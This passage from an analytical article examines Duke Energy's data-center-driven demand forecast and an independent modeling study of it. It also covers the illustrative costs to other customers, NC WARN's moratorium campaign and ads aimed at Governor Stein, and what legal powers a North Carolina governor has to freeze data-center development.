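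The firm set out to answer three questions:

- whether a reasonable mix of power plants and other resources could keep the grid reliable and meet the state's policy goals;
- which assumptions matter most for costs and risks;
- whether utilities are forecasting demand properly, and what they would need to build if the forecast changed.

### How the study works

Energy Futures Group first built a base case that copied the assumptions in Duke's 2025 resource plan wherever Duke had made them public. It then changed some of those assumptions and compared the results. The firm used the computer programs EnCompass, which looks for the cheapest set of plants that can meet forecast demand, and SERVM, which simulates many combinations of weather and equipment failures to estimate how often the grid would run short of power.

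The task force's technical subcommittee discussed the modeling at six meetings and voted on which scenarios to run. The consultants promised to record any assumption that 70% or fewer of the members supported, and they recorded none.

| Scenario | What changes from the base case |
|---|---|
| Alternative large load | Only large customers that have begun the process of connecting to the grid arrive |
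| Path to net zero | Emissions fall in a straight line from 2035 to the state's 2050 carbon goal, with policies to support this |
| Delayed hydrogen | New gas plants take longer to become able to burn hydrogen |
| Flexible large load | Large customers can join a program to cut their power use at certain times |
| Clean large load | Some large customers own and run enough emission-free power to supply themselves by 2040 |
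| Clean flexible large load | Combines the flexible and clean scenarios |

Two further runs tested different cost assumptions.

The hydrogen scenario matters for emissions because Duke assumes all its new gas plants will be able to burn pure hydrogen by 2050, so a plant built in 2032 could keep running after the carbon deadline. If hydrogen arrives late or costs too much, Duke would have to close the plant early, run it less or miss the deadline. David Neal of the Southern Environmental Law Center told S&P Global (2025) that many of the changes in Duke's 2025 plan abandoned "the need to be on the path to 2050 compliance".

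The consultants used only public data and the data that comes with a standard license for the software. Duke's contracts with data centers are confidential, so the base case only approximates Duke's plan. The model covers the territory of Duke's two Carolinas utilities, which includes parts of South Carolina and excludes the parts of North Carolina served by other utilities.

The base case is already somewhat out of date. Duke has since filed a newer plan for the two states, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Duke Energy Files 2026 Carolinas' Resource Plan*, and the Utilities Commission ruled on the 2025 plan in November. The Commission finished hearing witnesses months before the study appeared, so Duke's lawyers could not question the consultants about it under oath.

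### Where the 85% figure comes from

WSOC TV reported in *Report questions Duke Energy’s forecast for North Carolina’s energy demand* (2026) that the study attributes about 85% of the projected increase in electricity demand to large users, including data centers. UNC Media Hub reported a similar figure from Duke's October 2025 plan, in which data centers made up more than 85% of growth over the next 15 years. Duke expected annual electricity use in the Carolinas to rise by 80 billion kilowatt-hours over that period.

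The study's base case copies Duke's assumptions, so its 85% figure is probably Duke's own forecast rather than independent confirmation of it. People who distrust that forecast can't easily use the figure as evidence. If fewer data centers come than Duke expects, their share of growth will also be lower.

The figure also describes growth, not total demand. Duke's forecasts of 15-year net growth range from 16% to 60%, according to the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force's *Interim Report* (2026). If demand grew by 60% and large users caused 85% of the increase, these new users would consume about 32% of all electricity at the end of the period.

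Duke appears to have given a much lower share for data centers. WFAE (2026) reported in February that population growth and existing customers accounted for about a third of projected new demand in the Carolinas, and economic development accounted for the rest. Duke expected data centers to drive 75% of the demand from economic development by 2030, or about half of all projected new demand.

The two figures can both be right because data centers make up more of the growth in later years. The share may also depend on whether Duke measures peak demand or total annual use. If new data centers and new homes each added 1,000 megawatts to the peak, but data centers drew 80% of their peak on average and homes 40%, data centers would cause half of the growth in peak demand and two-thirds of the growth in electricity use.

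In Duke's forecast, 85% of the 80 billion kilowatt-hours equals a constant draw of about 7,800 megawatts. Data centers usually draw less than their full capacity. If they average 75% of it, as the state's Commerce Department assumed for its tax estimate, Duke's forecast implies roughly 10,400 megawatts of new data centers. The North Carolina Governor's Office counted about 6,300 megawatts in the state's "broad pipeline" in April 2026. Even if companies built all of that in Duke's territory, about 4,100 megawatts would have to come from South Carolina or from projects that were not yet in the pipeline.

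### If only customers already seeking a connection arrive

The scenario most relevant to the dispute over Duke's plants leaves out large customers that have not begun the connection process. WSOC TV reported that Duke is projecting "significantly more electricity demand" than the projects that have taken steps to connect would need. The Public Staff had already reached a similar conclusion by a different method, telling the Commission that Duke's forecast was probably too high.

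The example below shows what such a gap could be worth for each 1,000 megawatts of data centers that Duke expects but that never come. It uses the earlier hypothetical gas plant at $2.5 million per megawatt, the same demand charge of $15 per kilowatt per month, and a reserve margin of 22%. The reserve margin is spare capacity above expected peak demand, and the North Carolina Utilities Commission has authorized Duke to plan for 22% by 2031.

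| For each 1,000 megawatts that does not arrive | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Gas plants Duke does not need | 1,220 megawatts |
| Construction cost avoided | $3.05 billion |
| First-year cost of those plants, before fuel and operating costs | $354 million |
| Demand charges Duke does not collect | $180 million a year |
| Net saving for other customers in the first year | $174 million |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | 2.6 million metric tons a year |

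The 1,220 megawatts is a little less than the capacity of one of Duke's proposed combined-cycle units. The carbon figure is calculated as if gas plants would have supplied all the power, at 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. If the data center opens in Georgia instead, much of the carbon dioxide will be emitted there.

Other customers save only about half of what the plants would have cost, because the data centers would have paid for part of them. An estimate of Duke's avoided construction costs therefore overstates what households would save. The savings also depend on Duke finding out before it builds the plants that the data centers are dropping out. If they drop out after the plants are built, other customers lose the demand charges the data centers would have paid and still owe for the construction.

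This scenario is more useful for the next several years than for 2050. A company planning a data center for 2040 has no reason to apply for a connection now, so counting only current applicants will eventually make the forecast too low. In the near term the count could be too high, since companies that begin the process are not committed to building. Duke proposed to finish its new gas plants by 2033, so the near-term count is the most relevant to those plants.

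### Flexible and clean data centers

A data center that cuts its use in the few hours of highest demand can run on capacity that sits idle for the rest of the year, so Duke does not have to build a plant to serve it.

Dalia Patino-Echeverri of Duke University, which is separate from the utility, has estimated that cuts of 1% could free 3,700 megawatts at Duke Energy Carolinas and 1,800 at Duke Energy Progress, according to WUNC's *Study suggests utilities may be overbuilding and overspending* (2025). Together that is about half of the 10,400 megawatts of data centers that Duke Energy's forecast implies.

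The necessary cuts are small. Canary Media's *As data centers go up, North Carolina weighs how to handle energy* gave the example of data centers running at half capacity for 88 hours a year, which reduces their annual use by 0.5%. Duke's contracts allow it to cut a data center's supply for about 50 hours a year, or about 0.6% of annual use. Duke therefore already has some of the flexibility the research calls for, but it left this out of its planning model.

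Patino-Echeverri's study did not test how data centers would make the cuts. She suggested that they do more of their cooling at midday, when solar power is plentiful, since cooling can use up to 40% of their electricity. That would help on a hot evening but less before dawn in January, when Duke also runs short of power and data centers need less cooling. On those mornings, data centers would need batteries or generators, or have to postpone some computing.

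Tyler Norris, another Duke University researcher, urged the Commission to study voluntary cuts. He pointed to agreements Google had made with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which he called the first documented case of a utility building AI data centers' flexibility into its planning. Port City Daily's *North Carolina study finds surging AI industry could be powered* (2025) summarized the research in its headline as showing that the industry could grow "without new gas infrastructure", which is an overstatement if data centers keep arriving after they have used up the spare capacity.

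The clean scenario differs in both cost and emissions. A large customer that owns its solar farm or nuclear plant pays for it directly, so the plant never enters Duke's rate base. Other customers therefore owe nothing if it proves too expensive, and Duke's shareholders earn nothing on it. The large customer still needs Duke's grid and backup power, so Duke would have to charge it enough to cover the cost of both.

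In both scenarios, large customers choose whether to take part, so the results depend heavily on how many the consultants assumed would. Data center companies are more likely to join if doing so gets them connected sooner.

### The $50 billion headline

The News & Observer, a Raleigh newspaper, put the cost to consumers at $50 billion by 2050 in a headline. The figure probably comes from the Power Pathways study, whose model also ends in 2050. The figure alone does not show what data centers cost households, because that depends on what the $50 billion is compared with.

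If the cost figure is everything customers would pay for new power plants, part of it is for replacing old coal units and serving new residents, which customers would owe even without data centers. If it is the difference between Duke's forecast and a future with fewer data centers, it is closer to the cost of data centers, though the data centers would pay some of it themselves.

Spread evenly over the 25 years from 2026 to 2050, $50 billion is $2 billion a year. If Duke sold an average of 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would be 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, or $10 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours monthly.

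Planners often discount future costs, treating a dollar due in 2050 as worth much less than one due today. Payments of $2 billion a year for 25 years total $50 billion, but at a 7% discount rate their present value is about $23 billion. If the $50 billion is already discounted at that rate, the yearly payments would be about $4.3 billion.

Factories, stores and data centers would pay part of any $50 billion, as would customers in South Carolina, although the word "consumers" suggests households. A household's share would depend on rate decisions the Commission has not yet made.

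Nor is the figure comparable with Duke's five-year, six-state spending plan of $103 billion, which customers will repay, with a return, over several decades.

### Duke's evidence that the demand is real

Duke's strongest answer to the study is that more customers are making firm commitments. In October, Duke reported that firm data center projects in the Carolinas outnumbered tentative ones for the first time, according to *New report shows growing certainty for incoming data centers in the Carolinas* (Turner, 2026). However, the number of projects may not reflect total demand, because one 1,000-megawatt campus can draw more power than nine 60-megawatt projects combined.

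Duke has never treated every inquiry as a future customer. S&P Global reported that in May 2025 Duke had 43,000 megawatts of customer interest and service agreements for 540 megawatts, just over 1% of that interest. Developers can ask several utilities to power the same project, so most of the interest was unlikely to become demand.

Duke's signed data center agreements across all its states had reached 7,600 megawatts by May 2026, an increase of 2,700, according to *Duke Energy announces nearly $1.6 billion in profit* (Turner, 2026). By 5 November, the total for large customers was 7,800 megawatts. After rapid growth early in the year, Duke added only about 200 megawatts in six months. Companies may have been waiting to see the new tariff.

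Penrod (2026) reported in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* that the wider late-stage pipeline of 15,400 megawatts has barely changed since the first quarter. New projects may have replaced others that dropped out, but the steady total gives no sign that demand is still accelerating or collapsing.

In February, Duke chief executive Harry Sideris said of the projects under contract, "We don't anticipate any of those backing out." T&D World's *Duke Raises Rate Base Growth Forecast For Next Five Years* noted that reports of cancellations elsewhere in the country had begun to appear by then. Most of Duke's new data centers will not start drawing power until late 2027 or 2028, so nobody can yet check whether they use as much as their contracts allow.

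Duke is spending ahead of that test. Utility Dive reported that Duke added $16 billion to its five-year plan in February, making the plan the largest of any regulated American utility. The $103 billion total averages $1.7 billion a month. Industrial Info Resources reported in *Duke Energy Advances U.S. Natural Gas Generation Buildout* that Duke planned 14,000 megawatts of dispatchable generation (plants that operators can turn up when needed) and had already arranged for the workers and the equipment that takes longest to deliver. Ordering early protects Duke from delays if the demand arrives, but makes it more expensive to change plans if it doesn't.

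### Duke's forecasting record

NC WARN describes Duke's latest projection as the newest in a long series of exaggerated forecasts. But slow growth in the past shows that Duke exaggerated only if it had forecast faster growth. The latest projection also rests on different evidence, because most of the new demand would come from a limited number of projects whose progress regulators can follow, while earlier growth came from millions of homes and businesses.

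The forecast changes quickly because it relies on a few large projects. In early 2024, Duke estimated new large loads at 3,900 megawatts, according to Canary Media. Duke's 2025 plan implied about 10,400 megawatts of data centers by about 2040. The two numbers may cover different years, but a few decisions by Amazon or Microsoft could change the total more than ten years of population growth would.

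The task force has proposed exploring third-party forecasts, which would remove the suspicion that Duke inflates demand to justify plants it profits from. An outside forecaster would still need to see the confidential contracts. According to EDF's *How to make the data center buildout in North Carolina cleaner, cheaper*, two consultants from Daymark Energy Advisors also called for better data center forecasts at a Commission hearing on large loads, arguing that these would avoid unnecessary investment and emissions.

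In its November order, the North Carolina Utilities Commission dealt with the uncertainty partly by letting Duke spend money to keep options open. Duke may spend up to $440 million through 2028 on developing nuclear plants without committing to build one, and up to $55.6 million on early work for Bad Creek II, a hydropower project that stores energy by pumping water uphill. Duke must file its next plan in fall 2027, and the Commission can respond then if the forecast has changed. By that time, some of the 3,840 megawatts of gas plants in the order may be too far along to cancel cheaply.

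### Whether data centers raise other customers' bills

North Carolina State University researchers concluded that data centers will push up electricity prices, according to Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025). Joseph DeCarolis of the university said state and federal policies could ease the pressure. Duke spokesman Bill Norton responded that modernizing the energy system "has a cost that will impact all utilities nationwide", and that Duke was better placed than most because its rates were far below the national average. Low rates make an increase easier to bear but don't rule out that data centers are causing one.

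Higher overall electricity prices also don't determine what households will pay, because regulators decide how to divide the cost. Data centers have been built rapidly across the country for several years, but Neuman (2026) reported in *AI data centers* that it is still difficult to determine how much residential customers pay for them and how much they benefit.

The illustrative figures above help explain why researchers can reach opposite conclusions. A flexible 1,000-megawatt data center that runs on Duke's existing plants pays $180 million a year in demand charges, which lowers other customers' bills. One that requires new gas plants costs other customers $174 million more than it pays in the first year. Because these amounts are nearly equal, other customers' bills would stay about the same if half of the new data centers could use existing capacity.

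Patino-Echeverri estimates 5,500 megawatts of spare capacity, about half of the 10,400 megawatts in Duke's forecast. Based on these rough numbers, data centers would have little effect on other customers' bills if they were all flexible enough, but bills would go up if Duke built as though they were inflexible.

The price of new plants matters just as much. At $1.25 million per megawatt, half the assumed price, the gas plants for a 1,000-megawatt data center would cost about $177 million in the first year, and the demand charges would cover that cost. The "staggering" cost the Commission cited when it refused Duke's gas turbine project therefore matters beyond that one plant.

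Secrecy makes these effects harder to check. It can also raise household costs, according to a report described in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy asked regulators to approve gas plants for a data center but blacked out the name of its owner, Meta. Meta took no part in the case, and the environmental law group Earthjustice had to ask regulators to make Meta disclose how much power it expected to use. Duke's confidential contracts create a similar difficulty in North Carolina.

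## The petition, the records request and the November ads

NC WARN cannot see Duke's confidential contracts and has admitted that it has no straightforward way to make Duke reveal what the company spends on recruiting data centers. In the fall of 2026, the group instead requested records from state agencies, which must follow public records law. It then launched a petition, and on 10 November it announced its ads.

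### The records request

On 1 October NC WARN's attorney sent records requests to the governor's office and the Commerce Department. *NC WARN Files Public Right-to-Know Demand Over AI Data Centers* (Heilman, 2026) says the group wanted all records on the state employees who helped recruit data centers and the resources the state spent on recruiting them. NC WARN also asked how much time those employees had spent planning with developers and Duke, and invited news outlets to join the request.

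The answers could supply evidence that NC WARN's case lacks. Duke's executives have said the company recruits data centers, but nobody outside government knows how much the state helps. Emails and travel records could show whether officials found customers for Duke or only answered companies that were already interested. The records would reveal little about Duke's own spending.

North Carolina's public records law requires agencies to supply copies as promptly as possible but sets no fixed deadline. Agencies may withhold records about a particular company's plans to locate in the state while disclosure would interfere with the project, but only until the state announces the company's decision. Apart from any trade secrets, records about Amazon's campus should therefore be easier to get than records about projects still under negotiation.

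NC WARN does not seem to have received anything yet. On 4 December, its *Top News* included no announcement of a records release, a refusal or a lawsuit, and the group would probably have publicized any of these.

When NC WARN announced the request, it cited an August report by the NC Budget & Tax Center, which estimated that the state was putting billions of dollars into incentives for data centers. The Commerce Department's estimates make "billions" plausible if companies build everything they have planned. Most of that is tax the state would not collect, although NC WARN wrote of tax money "being doled out". The group also repeated the report's claim that data centers bring few permanent jobs and that these are low-paid. The small number of jobs is well established, but low pay is harder to reconcile with the wage standard that data centers must meet to qualify for the tax exemptions.

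By November, NC WARN was describing the request differently. Heilman wrote that the group had asked for records of the state's "assistance to Duke Energy in the recruiting activities". That wording assumes that the state helped Duke Energy, which is what the records were supposed to reveal.

### The petition

A few days after filing the request, NC WARN launched a petition to Governor Stein. Rita Leadem, the group's assistant director, had created the page on the website Change.org on 29 September. Leadem's *Demand a Moratorium on Data Centers in North Carolina* (2026) calls on Stein to do five things immediately:

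- impose a two-year moratorium on the development and approval of all new and proposed data centers;
- end state tax incentives and other subsidies for data centers;
- stop Duke from recruiting them;
- make sure that proposed and existing data centers promptly disclose all critical information to the public;
- set up a transparent, democratic process for decisions that puts the affected communities first.

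The petition had 2,464 verified signatures on 5 November, including 229 added that day. It had averaged about 65 a day since Leadem created the page, so signing was speeding up before NC WARN announced the ads. The total is small for a state of about 11 million people, roughly one signature for every 4,500 residents. Change.org checks that signers are real people, but that does not show they live in North Carolina.

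Stein already agreed with part of the second demand, but the plan his office discussed with lawmakers in June would not have fully ended the tax exemptions until the end of 2032, according to WFDD's *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers* (2026).

Leadem argues for the moratorium on the grounds that data centers are spreading faster than anyone can study their effects on the climate, people and the environment. That is a reasonable case for a pause, since the state's study of water use was not due until December. But it does not account for the proposed length of two years, twice that of the pause NC WARN said the Public Staff had recommended in June. The petition also sets no minimum size and does not define a data center, so it could stop a company's small server building as well as a hyperscale campus.

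NC WARN's *Duke Energy's Data Center Recruitment*, the campaign page that supports the petition, makes bolder claims, including a warning that Duke's new plants "could triple our power bills in the coming years". Bills would have to rise by almost 12% a year to triple in ten years. Duke expected its 2025 plan to raise them by an average of 2.1% a year, or about 23% over the decade. Duke has reason to estimate low, but NC WARN has not shown how it arrived at its much higher figure.

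NC WARN also says on its campaign page that many data centers use several million gallons of water a day, well above the 1.5 million that Watauga County's planning director gave for a large one. It adds that about two-thirds of proposed data centers are in areas that had a drought in the past year. The group also described a record-breaking drought across the region in 2026, so that share may reflect the weather more than developers' choice of sites.

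### Other groups turned to lawmakers

On 13 October another coalition called for a two-year moratorium, but asked state lawmakers to pass it. *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC* (Moody, 2026) lists the coalition's members as Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper, No Data Center Rural Hall and the Carolina Federation. Rural Hall is a small town near Winston-Salem, in Forsyth County, where a proposed county moratorium failed in 2026 over legal concerns.

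The coalition's demand was narrower than NC WARN's because it covered only hyperscale data centers. It resembled House Bill 1189, which would have halted permits for the largest data centers for two years but had already died in committee.

An earlier petition went further than either. The Greater Fayetteville Business Journal reported that the petition's organizers wanted the legislature to ban construction of new data centers, repeal the tax incentives and stop Duke from raising rates to pay for more data centers.

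The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy group, argued for statewide action when just over two dozen local governments had adopted moratoriums. It called the local approach "whack-a-mole" because projects turned away from one community could move to another with less protection. It also warned that an AI "bubble" could burst and leave behind unused data centers and power plants, a risk that also makes the size of Duke's exit fees important.

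NC WARN appealed to Stein, bypassing a legislature that had shown little interest in a freeze. This approach works only if a governor can order a freeze or persuade someone else to impose one. The group has been inconsistent about which it wants. In its June release, it urged Stein to "publicly demand" a moratorium, but in its petition it asks him to implement one.

### What the November ads contained

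The main ad is a 30-second video that NC WARN put on YouTube. It features Stein's June 2025 remark that he was "damn excited" about Amazon's planned data center in Richmond County. In announcing the video, Heilman quoted only that remark from it and wrote that the governor should now "make amends" by enacting a two-year freeze.

NC WARN also made a square web ad and used it to illustrate the announcement. The image's file name includes "latest lie", NC WARN's phrase for Duke's October agreement with technology companies, so the ad probably attacks Duke over that agreement, while the video focuses on Stein.

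NC WARN called the ads "statewide" but did not say which stations, websites or newspapers would carry them, how long they would run or what they cost. No later figures from the group or any broadcaster have turned up, so it is unclear whether the video reached a large television audience or mainly people who already follow NC WARN. Far more is known about the industry's summer advertising in the state, which cost $367,272.

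The group had disclosed more about an earlier campaign. NC WARN's *Statewide Ads Urge NC Governor Stein to Stop Duke Energy's Climate-Wrecking Practices* (2025) announced a 30-second video for television newscasts, YouTube and other platforms, with still versions on social media and news websites. The first round was to run for 12 weeks.

### How the message to Stein changed

The November ads were at least the fourth set that NC WARN had aimed at Stein in less than two years. The first campaign was in March 2025. That October, NC WARN (2025) used more statewide ads to ask why he wasn't pushing Duke to change course. A third set followed in March 2026.

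NC WARN's *Statewide Ads Criticize NC Governor for Promoting Duke Energy Deception* (2026) accused Stein of "dancing atop the fence" between Duke Energy's leaders and climate scientists. It quoted Drew Shindell, a climate scientist at Duke University, who called the need to change course "really an emergency". NC WARN also said that 61 scientists, led by Shindell, and more than 300 businesses and organizations had asked the governor to act.

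| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Format** | 30-second video, online and print ads | 30-second video and a web ad |
| **Where the ads ran** | News outlets, not named | Not stated |
| **Complaint about Stein** | He would not side with scientists against Duke | He celebrated data centers and helped recruit them |
| **What he should do** | Tell the public that Duke is a top polluter and oppose its new gas and nuclear plants | Freeze data center development for two years |
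| **Main subject** | Climate change, with no mention of data centers | Data centers, with one sentence on fossil fuels |

NC WARN was still targeting Duke, because a freeze on data centers would weaken the company's case for new gas and nuclear plants, but its argument had changed. In March the group asked Stein to speak out about climate change, and in November it asked him to freeze data center development, which dozens of local governments had already paused locally. NC WARN has not explained the change. Data centers probably gave it a larger audience, because local opposition had grown quickly and included people who worried more about noise, water or power bills than about the climate.

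The change was gradual. NC WARN's *Tell Gov. Stein to Rein In Duke Energy's Climate-Wrecking Greed* (2025), the website for the earlier ads, offers visitors a ready-made email to the governor. The email opens with climate change and Duke's power plants, and the request for a moratorium on data centers comes only near the end. NC WARN must have added that request after the June hearing, because the email cites the Public Staff's expert.

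NC WARN had also offered Stein a truce in a letter of 10 June, the day after the hearing opened. Warren (2026) wrote that the group was "eager to join with you" instead of continuing to escalate its criticism. Fifteen days later, the group sent Stein its first demand for a moratorium.

### Checking the announcement

The table lists the factual claims in the 10 November announcement, along with the rhetoric that depends on them.

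| Claim | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stein was "damn excited" about Amazon's data center | Fact | True |
| He "celebrated the influx" of data centers | Fact, loosely worded | Mostly true: he praised Amazon and wanted similar companies to follow |
| He stopped praising them as opposition grew | Fact about his tone, inference about the reason | His tone changed, but the reason is unproven |
| He aided the recruitment of data centers | Inference | True of his public promotion; the extent of any help to Duke is unknown |
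| Data centers are "notorious" for air, water and noise pollution | Rhetoric based on real complaints | The effects depend on the site, and there are few local measurements |
| They repeatedly drive up power bills | Inference | Possible if Duke builds new plants for them, but not yet shown for Duke's customers |
| Duke used data center "hype" to plan new fossil fuel plants | Fact mixed with rhetoric | Data centers do account for most of the forecast growth, but many have signed contracts |
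| Duke's fossil fuel expansion leads the nation | Fact | Unconfirmed: its spending plan is the largest of any regulated US utility, but covers much besides gas |
| Duke falsely claimed that the October agreement would protect other customers | Inference | Overstated: the agreement gave them partial protection |
| Duke won "gushing praise" for the agreement | Rhetoric based on fact | The attorney general praised it, while environmental groups criticized it |
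| NC WARN began calling for a moratorium in June, then filed the records request and launched the petition | Fact | True |
| Stein helped fuel the "data center frenzy" | Inference | Weak: the tax breaks and Duke's recruiting of large customers began before he took office |
| He has the authority to impose a freeze | Legal claim | Depends on the powers that state law gives a governor |

Turner reported that firm projects had begun to outnumber tentative ones, which made the word "hype" harder to defend in November than it would have been a year earlier. Signed contracts with minimum payments are evidence of real demand, even if some of the projects fail.

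Stein had been saying for months, much as NC WARN had, that data centers were raising power bills. In *Stein questions whether state's data center incentives still make sense*, White quoted an April post on X in which the governor asked why the state should subsidize data centers "when they are making everyone else's power bills go up". Less than two weeks before announcing the ads, NC WARN published a release headlined "Gov. Stein is Right about Data Centers Driving up NC Power Bills 70%", according to its *Articles & News Releases*. In the same release, NC WARN criticized him for hoping that regulators, Duke and technology companies would change on their own.

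Their agreement makes the video's quotation look dated, though it doesn't prove that data centers have raised bills. Stein made the quoted remark in 2025 while welcoming one project. By November 2026 he was warning about what data centers cost other customers, and NC WARN disagreed with him mainly about what to do about it.

### Replies, coverage and later events

By early December, no reply to the ads from Stein, Duke Energy or the data center industry had turned up, and neither had any news coverage. NC WARN's website, which often reposts articles by other outlets, had none about the ads. Local stations and newspapers rarely report on the advertising they carry, so the lack of coverage doesn't show that few people saw the ads.

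Duke has made its case for recruiting on other occasions. In a filing that NC WARN quoted in April, Duke said it was supporting "economic vitality in the Carolinas" by working with current and prospective customers to plan for their energy needs. The Data Center Coalition had already objected to ending the tax exemptions, and a two-year freeze would go much further. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quoted a critic who called predictability "one of North Carolina's competitive strengths" and said that a patchwork of rules makes it harder to invest. A statewide freeze would make the rules uniform but would reassure few investors.

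The North Carolina Utilities Commission ruled on Duke's resource plan six days after NC WARN announced the ads. Jim Warren, the group's director, responded that the Commission had "once again rubber stamped" Duke's plans to burn more fossil fuels for data centers. The Commission said its review included twelve days of expert testimony, five public hearings and statements from more than 600 people. It approved only part of the gas capacity Duke had proposed.

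In September the Commission had also refused Duke permission for a 255-megawatt gas plant intended partly for data centers, so "rubber stamped" is too strong. But Canary Media's *Duke Energy wants to build a new gas plant* called that refusal a rare step, which partly supports NC WARN's view that Duke usually gets what it asks for.

Warren also objected that customers would pay hundreds of millions of dollars to study "experimental" nuclear plants. The amount is right, since the Commission allowed up to $440 million. The word "experimental" fits the small modular reactors Duke is considering better than it fits the AP1000, a large reactor design that the order also covers and that already produces power in Georgia.

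On 19 November, WWAY's *North Carolina governor slams approved Duke Energy rate hike as ‘too high’* (2026) reported that Stein objected to Duke's rate increase. Regulators had approved the increase days earlier, in a separate decision from the resource plan. Stein is not known to have taken a public position on NC WARN's proposed two-year freeze.

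## Whether the governor can order a freeze, and what it would change

In announcing the ads, Heilman wrote that Governor Stein should use "his authority and political power" to impose a two-year freeze, but did not name a law that would let Stein do so. A North Carolina governor has no general power to stop private construction. Stein could slow some projects through the departments he runs and press regulators and legislators to act. A freeze covering every data center in the state, as NC WARN's petition requests, would almost certainly need an act of the legislature.

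| Power | What Stein could do | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders | Direct the departments he controls | Local zoning approvals and signed power contracts |
| Environmental permits | Ask for closer review of data centers | Projects that already have their state permits |
| Emergency powers | Restrict utility connections, if other elected officers agree | Data centers in general, since ordinary development is not an emergency |
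| Recruiting and incentives | Stop the Commerce Department from courting data centers | Tax exemptions set by law, county grants and Duke's recruiting |
| Utilities Commission | Appoint two of the five members | Anything the other three members vote to allow |
| Legislation | Recommend a freeze, and sign it if it passes | Anything, until both chambers pass a bill |

### Executive orders

An executive order is a governor's written instruction to the executive branch. Under *Article III* of the state constitution, the governor must "take care that the laws be faithfully executed". A state statute, *Policy-making authority and administrative powers of Governor; delegation*, makes the governor responsible for executive branch policy, subject to the constitution and state law. Stein can therefore tell a department how to use the discretion that the law gives it, but he can't create a ban that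 legislators have not passed.

Part of the executive branch does not answer to the governor, because voters separately elect nine other officers, including the attorney general, the treasurer and the commissioners of agriculture, labor and insurance. In an advisory opinion, the North Carolina Attorney General (1990) concluded that a governor could not extend an executive order to those officers' appointees, because doing so would take over the officers' power and amount to making law. The opinion is old and does not bind courts, but its reasoning would apply to a data center order.

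The legislature gives cities and counties their power over land use, including the power to adopt moratoriums. An executive order could not withdraw a rezoning or building permit that a county had granted, or cancel a contract between Duke and a data center company. Even the legislature would find it difficult to cancel such a contract, because the US Constitution restricts state laws that impair existing contracts.

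### Environmental permits

An executive order would most affect state environmental permits. A large data center usually needs an air permit for its backup generators, and some sites also need stormwater or wetland permits. The Department of Environmental Quality, which handles most of these, is part of Stein's administration.

But the department has to judge applications by the standards in state and federal law. If it refused to consider one only because it was for a data center, the developer could sue, and the department would need to show that some statute allowed the refusal. Stein would have a stronger legal position if he asked the department to look more closely at generator exhaust or water pollution, where the rules give it some discretion. That would delay some projects and change others without freezing development.

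Permits also have little to do with the complaint about power bills. A data center with clean generators and a suitable site could meet every environmental standard and still need a new power plant.

### Emergency powers

A governor can do much more during a state of emergency. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Additional powers of the Governor during state of emergency* allows the governor to impose economic controls on "all resources, materials, and services" and to control the extension of public utility services. On paper, Stein could use the power over utilities to stop Duke from connecting new data centers.

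The governor would first need an emergency. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Definitions* requires widespread or severe damage, injury or loss, or an imminent threat of it, from causes such as weather, accidents, disease, riots or the failure of technology. It also covers supply chain disruptions that threaten a local government's ability to provide services such as electricity and water. Companies lawfully planning data centers don't meet this definition. A severe drought might, but blocking buildings that won't use water for several years would not relieve it.

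Stein would also need at least five of the nine other elected officers on the Council of State to agree. Anyone who does not answer within 48 hours counts as agreeing. Republicans won five of the nine offices in 2024, so Stein, a Democrat, would need at least one Republican to agree or not answer in time.

A state of emergency is also, by default, much shorter than the two-year freeze NC WARN wants. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Gubernatorial or legislative declaration of state of emergency*, a statewide emergency ends after 30 days if the Council does not concur and after 60 days if it does. Only a new law can extend it, and if legislators decline, the governor may not declare a similar emergency over the same events.

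"Statewide" here means at least two-thirds of the counties, or 67 of the 100. An emergency covering fewer counties has no automatic end date, so in theory Stein could keep one in force in up to 66 counties indefinitely. He would still need the Council's consent to control utility connections, and a court could find that there was no emergency.

### Recruiting and incentives

Stein could, on his own authority, order the Commerce Department to stop recruiting data centers. The department could stop advertising sites and offering help to developers, and withhold support for discretionary grants. This is the part of NC WARN's campaign that he could satisfy most easily.

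A freeze by the governor might not change much. Amazon's cash grants, for example, come from Richmond County, not the state. The sales tax exemption for equipment is set by law, so the Commerce Department can't deny it to a company that meets the conditions. In June, Stein proposed that the state stop accepting new applications for data center tax incentives after 2026, according to WFDD, but he needed legislators to make that change, and they didn't.

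The governor also has no authority over Duke's sales staff. The Utilities Commission could refuse to let Duke charge customers for recruiting data centers, but Duke could continue at its shareholders' expense unless legislators or the Commission prohibited it.

### The Utilities Commission

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Number; appointment; terms; qualifications; chairman; vacancies; compensation; other employment prohibited* lets the governor appoint two of the Commission's five members. The state treasurer appoints one, and the legislature appoints two on the recommendation of the House speaker and the Senate leader. Members serve six-year terms, so a governor may have to wait years for a seat to open. Stein's two appointees would need a third vote to decide anything, and he can't tell them how to rule.

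Stein's administration could instead ask the Commission for a narrower measure, such as stopping Duke from signing contracts with very large customers until the Commission decides how to calculate the charge for power plants those customers leave behind. This would resemble the one-year pause that NC WARN attributed to a Public Staff witness in June. Duke could object that it has a legal duty to serve customers in its territory, and it is unclear whether the Commission could suspend that duty for one kind of customer. But the Commission is already considering the subject, and a short delay would keep more companies from signing before they know the price.

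Stein has had some success in pressing others to act, but he had the support of legislative leaders on the electricity tax exemption and of the attorney general on the tariff. None of them is known to support a freeze.

### New York's executive order

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide pause on data centers. It is the best precedent for what NC WARN wants, but it is much narrower than many headlines made it sound.

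New York's order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications for certain discretionary permits to build or expand data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, while another department studies the effects of data centers on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* links the study to New York's environmental review law, which requires state agencies to consider the effects of projects they approve.

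DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists several exemptions:

- projects whose state applications were already complete;
- permits and approvals from local governments;
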